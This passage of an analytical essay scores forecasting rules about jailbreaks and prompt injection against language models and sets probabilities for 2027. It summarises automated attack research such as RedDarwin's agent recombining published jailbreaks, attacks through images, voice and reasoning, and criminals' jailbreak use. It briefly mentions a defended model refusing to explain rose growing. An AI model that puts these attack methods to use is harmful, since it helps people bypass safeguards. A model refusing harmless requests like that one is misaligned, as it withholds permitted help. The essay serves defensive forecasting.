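| Automation | July 2023, from GCG | programs would take over role-play and persuasion | PAIR automated role-play by October 2023, and reasoning models ran whole conversations by 2025 | hit |
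| Weakest target | October 2023, from the translation attacks | attackers would abandon well-defended targets | some switched models, but nobody counts attacks by language or subject | too vague |
| Recombination | July 2023, from the combined attacks of Wei and colleagues | techniques that developers had blocked would keep working as parts of new attacks | role-play and ciphers were still in use in 2026, mostly inside larger attacks | hit |
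| Investment | December 2025, from the AI Security Institute's trends report | costs in 2026 would vary mainly by developer and subject | FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others | hit |

Four hits out of five is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems, because none of them specifies a success rate or a deadline, so weak or late attacks would also have counted as hits. There has also been only a year in which the investment rule could have failed.

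### How soon new abilities got attacks

The new-abilities rule is the easiest to test, because the release of each ability and the first published attack on it both have dates. The table counts prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, since browsing mainly exposed models to text written by strangers. The browsing attack comes from Greshake and colleagues, and the long-context attack from Anil and colleagues. The others come from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

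| Ability | Public release | First well-known attack through it | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | February 2023, Bing Chat | February 2023 | 0 |
| Image input | April 2023, open-weight chat models that accept images | June 2023 | 2 |
| Visible reasoning | November 2024, a preview of DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | 3 |
| Voice | September 2023, ChatGPT | May 2024 | 8 |
| Long context | May 2023, Claude's 100,000-token window | April 2024 | 11 |

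The median gap is three months. Some of the dates are debatable, but other reasonable choices change the median very little. If image input is dated from September 2023, when ChatGPT began accepting images, the attack came three months before the ability, and the median is still three. Dating visible reasoning from the full release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 lowers the median to two. The attack dates are less certain than the release dates. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that even the first AI jailbreak has no single, well-documented date. Any earlier attack that researchers have overlooked would make a gap shorter.

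Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record like this into a probability. If something happened in k of n cases, the estimated chance that it will happen in the next case is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Adding 1 to the number of successes and 2 to the number of cases prevents a short run of successes from producing a forecast of 100%. All five abilities had an attack within a year, so the estimate for the next one is 6/7, or 86%. The browsing and image attacks came before July 2023, when the rule could first have been stated. Without them, the record is three out of three and the estimate is 4/5, or 80%. Three of the five attacks came within six months, so the estimate for that shorter window is 4/7, or 57%.

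The formula assumes that the cases are independent, like repeated tosses of one coin, but they aren't. Images and speech mostly gave attackers a new way to deliver familiar requests to similar models. Some of the researchers were also the same. Shen led both the large study of DAN-style prompts and the voice study.

Models also share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. Attacks transferred more readily between models with similar internal representations of harmless prompts, so an attack that succeeds on one such model is more likely to succeed on the next. If the five cases are only as informative as two independent ones, the estimate falls to 75%.

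The choice of abilities probably favours the rule as well, because people remember the abilities that attackers exploited better than the ones they ignored.

### A direct test of automation and recombination

If blocked attacks still contain useful parts, an automated system should be able to rebuild them into stronger attacks. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning 47 published jailbreaks into programs that an AI agent could edit. The agent revised and combined these programs, invented new ones, and kept only the versions that did better on four development models.

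Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 60.5% with the same basic disguise, so the disguise still worked and only the original way of using it was out of date.

The agent could have been overfitting to the 50 requests and four models it practised on. To check for this, Ma and colleagues stopped the process, added three models, and tested the best attacks on 50 new requests. The 11 selected attacks succeeded 76.3% of the time on average, compared with 38.5% for the five best original attacks. On the three added models alone, the rates were 64.6% and 37.5%.

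The agent's three best combinations of existing techniques and its three best inventions did almost equally well in development, averaging about 98% and 97%. On the new requests, the combinations averaged 85% and the inventions 72%. The comparison is rough, because it covers only three attacks of each kind and the agent could study existing attacks before inventing its own, but combining existing techniques evidently still produces strong attacks.

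In a final test, coding agents could choose any of the attacks and query the target up to ten times per request. They succeeded on all 50 requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three months earlier, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its attacks didn't adapt to the model's replies, and its requests concerned the weapons and cyberattacks that OpenAI guards against most heavily. The requests in *RedDarwin* came from a general collection of harmful questions. Both differences probably help explain the contrasting results, and the investment rule would predict the effect of the second.

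The automation rule is limited because programs took over people's methods quickly but for years did not match the best people. In 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that manual attacks still found the worst failures. They listed personas, long conversations and social engineering as tactics that programs had difficulty searching for. AI attackers now use all three. A forecaster in 2023 would have been right to expect automation, but not to expect it to replace human red-teamers within two years.

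### Did attackers move to weaker targets?

FAR.AI's *AI in 2025* states the weakest-target rule as a fact: "Bad actors gravitate to the most vulnerable systems." The best evidence comes from people who discuss crime online. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used software to search more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. They read more than 3,000 threads closely and later added data up to July 2026.

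Until late 2024, sellers on these forums advertised "dark AI", which they described as chatbots without safeguards, often retrained for crime. Most of the discussion was requests for free access, and few people said the tools had helped them. In 2024, the apparent makers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that a well-known jailbreak would do the same job.

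Users then turned to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots, which worked at first. After late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many reported that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than the American models. Others began sharing old jailbreaks for open-weight models, which they ran on their own computers. These models were slower and less useful and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues, whose paper is otherwise critical of the AI industry, conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse by novices harder.

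Some attackers therefore did switch to less protected models, which supports a narrow version of the rule. But many forum users didn't need to switch, because they wanted ordinary coding help that any chatbot would give. The study also can't show whether attackers moved between languages or subjects. To serve as a forecast, the rule must state a starting share, a later share and how to count them.

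The investment rule is more precise, but it can become circular. Outsiders rarely know how much a developer invests in defending a subject, and if they infer the investment from the difficulty of the attack, no result can contradict the rule. For example, the guess that Google and SpaceXAI protected biology first rests only on how hard it was to jailbreak their models on that subject. A published list of protected subjects, such as Anthropic's list for Fable 5, is better evidence because a developer can publish it before anyone tests the model.

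"Investment" also has to include training as well as filters. An online essay also called *AI in 2025* argued that models themselves were barely becoming more robust and that the practical gains came from auxiliary models around them. That was a fair description of weapons-related jailbreaks in 2025. Training has since made some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, much less vulnerable to prompt injection, and a forecaster who looked only for filters would have missed that improvement.

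### Forecasts that people made in advance

Forecasts published before the attacks are stronger evidence than rules written years later. Wei and colleagues have the best record. In 2023 they correctly predicted that larger models would not solve the problem and that new abilities would create new weaknesses, though ciphers worked sooner than they expected. Their forecasts were arguably vague because they gave no dates, but they contradicted the popular view that smarter models would recognize attacks.

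Greshake and colleagues were right that hidden instructions would become a serious problem once models had tools, and the EchoLeak flaw later matched their warning about data theft. Their long list of threats was a good guide to what developers should test. But they did not rank the threats or say how common each would be, so the list was little use for predicting how much harm to expect.

Davies's forecast that attacks would grow more complex is harder to score because nobody has defined complexity. The AI Security Institute's automated attack on the classifiers of Anthropic and OpenAI took months to develop, which fits the forecast. But *RedDarwin* shows that an attack with many parts may now be quick to build because an AI agent assembles it. Complexity is probably rising if it means the number of parts, but it may soon fall if it means human effort. The verdict is "too vague", although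 the direction looks right for the best-defended subjects.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. This is too vague as a forecast because, without a deadline, it can't be proven wrong. Whether it has come true also depends on which systems count. The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before launch, but the only public claim about Fable 5, from Pliny the Liberator, remains unverified. Anthropic's statement was still useful as a warning to customers and officials who expected perfect safeguards.

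A few people have attached dates to their forecasts. In 2024, Davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, said he expected jailbreaks to be a solved problem by the end of the year. He cited circuit breakers, then a new defence. The forecast was clearly wrong, because adaptive attackers later beat circuit breakers every time. People could bet on the claim in *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold. By December 2024, the market probability was 4%.

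The traders were right, but the question was poorly designed. It would resolve "yes" if three respected figures publicly agreed that the problem was solved, and its author, who had bet on "yes", would judge who counted as respected. The comments below it show how promising the defence looked at the time. One noted that three models in a public contest with about 500 registered participants were still unbroken, and another said that making language models robust looked much easier than doing the same for image recognition. But others complained that a protected model refused to explain how to grow roses.

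In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers for probabilities on about 30 specific questions, so that they could later check whether they had been wrong and how confidently. A Manifold market labelled as one of Carlini's questions, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, covers when an open-weight model will reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection. To qualify, a leading model must have been available for some time without any research paper showing how to break it. At one point, traders put the chance at 22% by January 2026 and 51% by January 2027. With less than a month left, 51% looks far too high, since the open-weight models that Cisco tested in 2025 and FAR.AI tested in 2026 all had serious weaknesses. Only seven people had traded, though, so these probabilities are weak evidence of expert opinion.

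The nearest thing to an expert survey is an informal poll of 22 people at a machine-learning conference. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) asked them to name the worst result of prompt injection they expected that year, and they could give several answers. About a dozen named malicious code written by a hijacked programming agent, and about as many named stolen data. Five expected hidden text to influence people's opinions or purchases on a large scale, and three expected attackers to take money.

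EchoLeak showed that data theft was possible in a major product, but not that anyone had used the flaw to steal data. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 fits some of the less popular answers better. A few people expected other misuse, such as AI-assisted hacking, to matter more, and several thought attackers would have easier methods than prompt injection. The hackers jailbroke Claude with a cover story and did not need to hijack anyone else's agent. Only one person mentioned defences, which Jagielski took as a sign that nobody expected a complete solution in 2025, and none appeared that year.

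The most useful answers were the most specific. One researcher guessed that prompt injection would cause less than $10 million in damage by the end of the year. Another predicted that no real attack would be reported in two major newspapers. Someone could check the second prediction with a search, but checking the first would require a reliable total of the damage.

In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* set out nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen and how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute. Most of them can be scored only after the first major attack has occurred.

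### Image recognition and malware

Forecasters in 2022 also had two older contests to learn from. In image recognition, researchers had spent about a decade on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a program misidentify them. The problem was unusually well defined. An attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and the attack succeeded if the program gave the wrong label. Even so, Rando and colleagues describe the problem as largely unsolved, and many defences looked strong only because their developers had tested them badly.

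A forecaster who knew that record would have expected most published jailbreak defences to fail once attackers adapted, and most did. In March 2023, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* made a similar argument from the same history. It noted that every current machine-learning system was vulnerable, yet AI safety researchers often assumed that the problem would solve itself.

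A forecaster relying on the record of attacks on image classifiers would have been wrong about methods. Automated attacks on classifiers consistently worked better than attacks made by people, but early automated attacks on chatbots did not. Chatbots also face a far larger set of possible attacks, because they accept any text and there is no obvious equivalent to limiting how much an attacker can change an image's pixels. Judges also often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

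Rando and colleagues concluded that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. That now looks too pessimistic for the best-defended subjects. One possible reason, which the researchers mention as an argument others make, is that an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a jailbreak defence only has to stop certain behaviour, whatever the prompt. Output filters take advantage of this difference.

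Malware is a closer comparison for day-to-day defence. Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which blocks known attacks and may catch some new ones. Research on Android malware had already found that detectors get worse as attackers change their methods, and jailbreak detectors also got worse within months. A forecaster who knew the malware research would have expected regular updates to work fairly well against common attacks and to always be necessary.

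According to Hughes and colleagues, who draw on earlier work on cybercrime, new classes of vulnerability rarely come from criminal forums. Academics, security companies and governments discover most of them, and criminals adapt the results. Many jailbreaks spread in the same way, with a few people inventing them and many others copying them.

Malware is a better guide to attacks on open-weight models than to attacks on hosted ones. A malware author can buy antivirus software and test against it in private, and an attacker can practise on an open-weight model in the same way. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to its developer, who can count the attempts and close the account.

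### Objections

The five rules drew attention partly because they had worked, which is a reason to distrust them. A longer list would include failures. In 2024, someone could have proposed that smarter models would recognize jailbreaks, or that changes to a model's internal workings would stop them, and both ideas had serious supporters. Scoring the rules only on later events reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The only real solution is to record forecasts before the events.

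Another complaint is that published research overstates novelty, because researchers get credit for new attacks while ordinary criminals keep using whatever works. The forum study strongly supports this. AI made up a small part of the forums' discussion, and no AI-related topic exceeded 100 new threads in a month. The main uses of AI were spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, and novices who wanted to hack still preferred ready-made scripts to AI-written code.

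The five rules therefore barely matter to a company worried about spam, but they matter more where one skilled attacker could do great harm. The forum study excluded states and organised crime groups, and successful criminals have little reason to post their methods. The espionage campaign was well organised and highly automated, although its method of deception was simple. Developers should use records of real misuse to forecast how common an attack will be, and research to forecast what a determined attacker could do.

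Attackers can also read forecasts, so a report that a model is weak in one language can help criminals as well as developers. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) measured a version of this problem in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break one another's prompt defences and can see the attacks made against them. Of the successful attacks in the sample, 23.2% reused text that the attacker had earlier received from another player. Players were much more likely to copy attacks that had beaten them than ones that had nearly worked.

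Developers whose models were attacked also improved their defences, and attacks from the same family then succeeded less often. Publishing the attacks helped both attackers and developers, but the attackers copied the exact wording, so a forecast that "attacks will come through a new kind of input" gives away much less than a working prompt. A forecast can also fail to come true because developers prepared well enough, so forecasters should record how developers responded before calling it a miss.

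Finally, knowing which family an attack will belong to isn't enough to predict the specific prompt. One of the attacks in *RedDarwin* succeeded 96.5% of the time on the development models but only 12% of the time on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another rose from 78% to 84%. No general rule would have predicted which attack would work on Gemini.

A defender may not need the exact prompt to detect an attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found that many jailbreaks, including newer ones that manipulate a model's reasoning, keep recognisable patterns. Its detector could identify most kinds of attack from their general strategy alone, but for PAIR and TAP it also needed to examine the wording and learn from new examples.

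A developer can also generate likely prompts from a known family of attacks. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* used GPT-4o to extract ideas from a large collection of jailbreak papers, then trained an attacking model on them while training a second model to resist. The first version of the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against a model with circuit breakers and 57% against one with latent adversarial training. Ideas from published research were therefore enough to break both defences, which were supposed to handle unfamiliar attacks.

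An alarm is the best preparation for a family of attacks that nobody has predicted. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a method that monitors a stream of prompts for signs of attacks from a source unlike any already known. The method doesn't require knowing whether an individual attack succeeded. Constant monitoring makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run once a day on independent data, would produce at least one false alarm in 30 days about 79% of the time. A usable monitor therefore needs a threshold that accounts for repeated checks.

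### Forecasts for 2027

The surviving rules support four forecasts. Their probabilities are judgements informed by the counts above. A forecast lapses if the product or test it depends on never appears.

If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publicly releases a new type of input or tool between January and June 2027, there is a 70% chance that a named research team will publish an attack through it by 31 December of that year. To count, the attack must get the model to help with at least half of a set of 50 or more harmful requests, and the model must refuse at least 90% of the same requests when a user types them plainly. The 70% estimate lies between Laplace's figures for six months and a year. Developers can prepare by testing every known jailbreak through the new route before release and making sure their existing filters cover it.

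There is also a 70% probability that automated recombination will keep working on ordinary harmful requests. The forecast is that by 31 December 2027, a published system that builds on known jailbreaks will succeed on at least 80% of the requests in a test of 50 or more, using at most ten queries per request. The requests will come from StrongREJECT, the collection used for the final tests in *RedDarwin*. The system must reach that rate against the most capable generally available models from at least two of the same three companies, and each model must have been released in 2027. This is a harder test than the one in *RedDarwin*, where two of the models were mid-range versions. The forecast fails if published attempts reach that rate on only one company's model or on none. The forecast is reason enough to run a similar search before each release and to train filters on combinations of old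 attacks as well as on the originals.

There is an 80% probability that the gap between developers will persist. In the last update of FAR.AI's leaderboard in 2027, at least one hosted model released that year will have a universal jailbreak with an estimated cost below $1,000 in some domain, and at least one other will have none in any domain. This forecast would be wrong if every developer protected its models or if every developer failed to. FAR.AI's publicity makes the first outcome more likely, since Google and SpaceXAI now know where their models are weak and competitors have shown that better protection is possible. Until the gap closes, organisations that buy AI systems should ask for results on the subjects they worry about.

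There is an 85% chance that prompts alone will continue to break leading open-weight models. This forecast covers the three models released since January that rank highest on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index on 30 June 2027. For at least two of them, someone will publish results within 90 days of release showing a jailbreak that works on at least 90% of 50 or more harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. The jailbreak must work without changing the model's parameters. Before releasing a model, developers should therefore measure how much help a fully jailbroken copy would give an attacker, and remove the most dangerous material from its training data.
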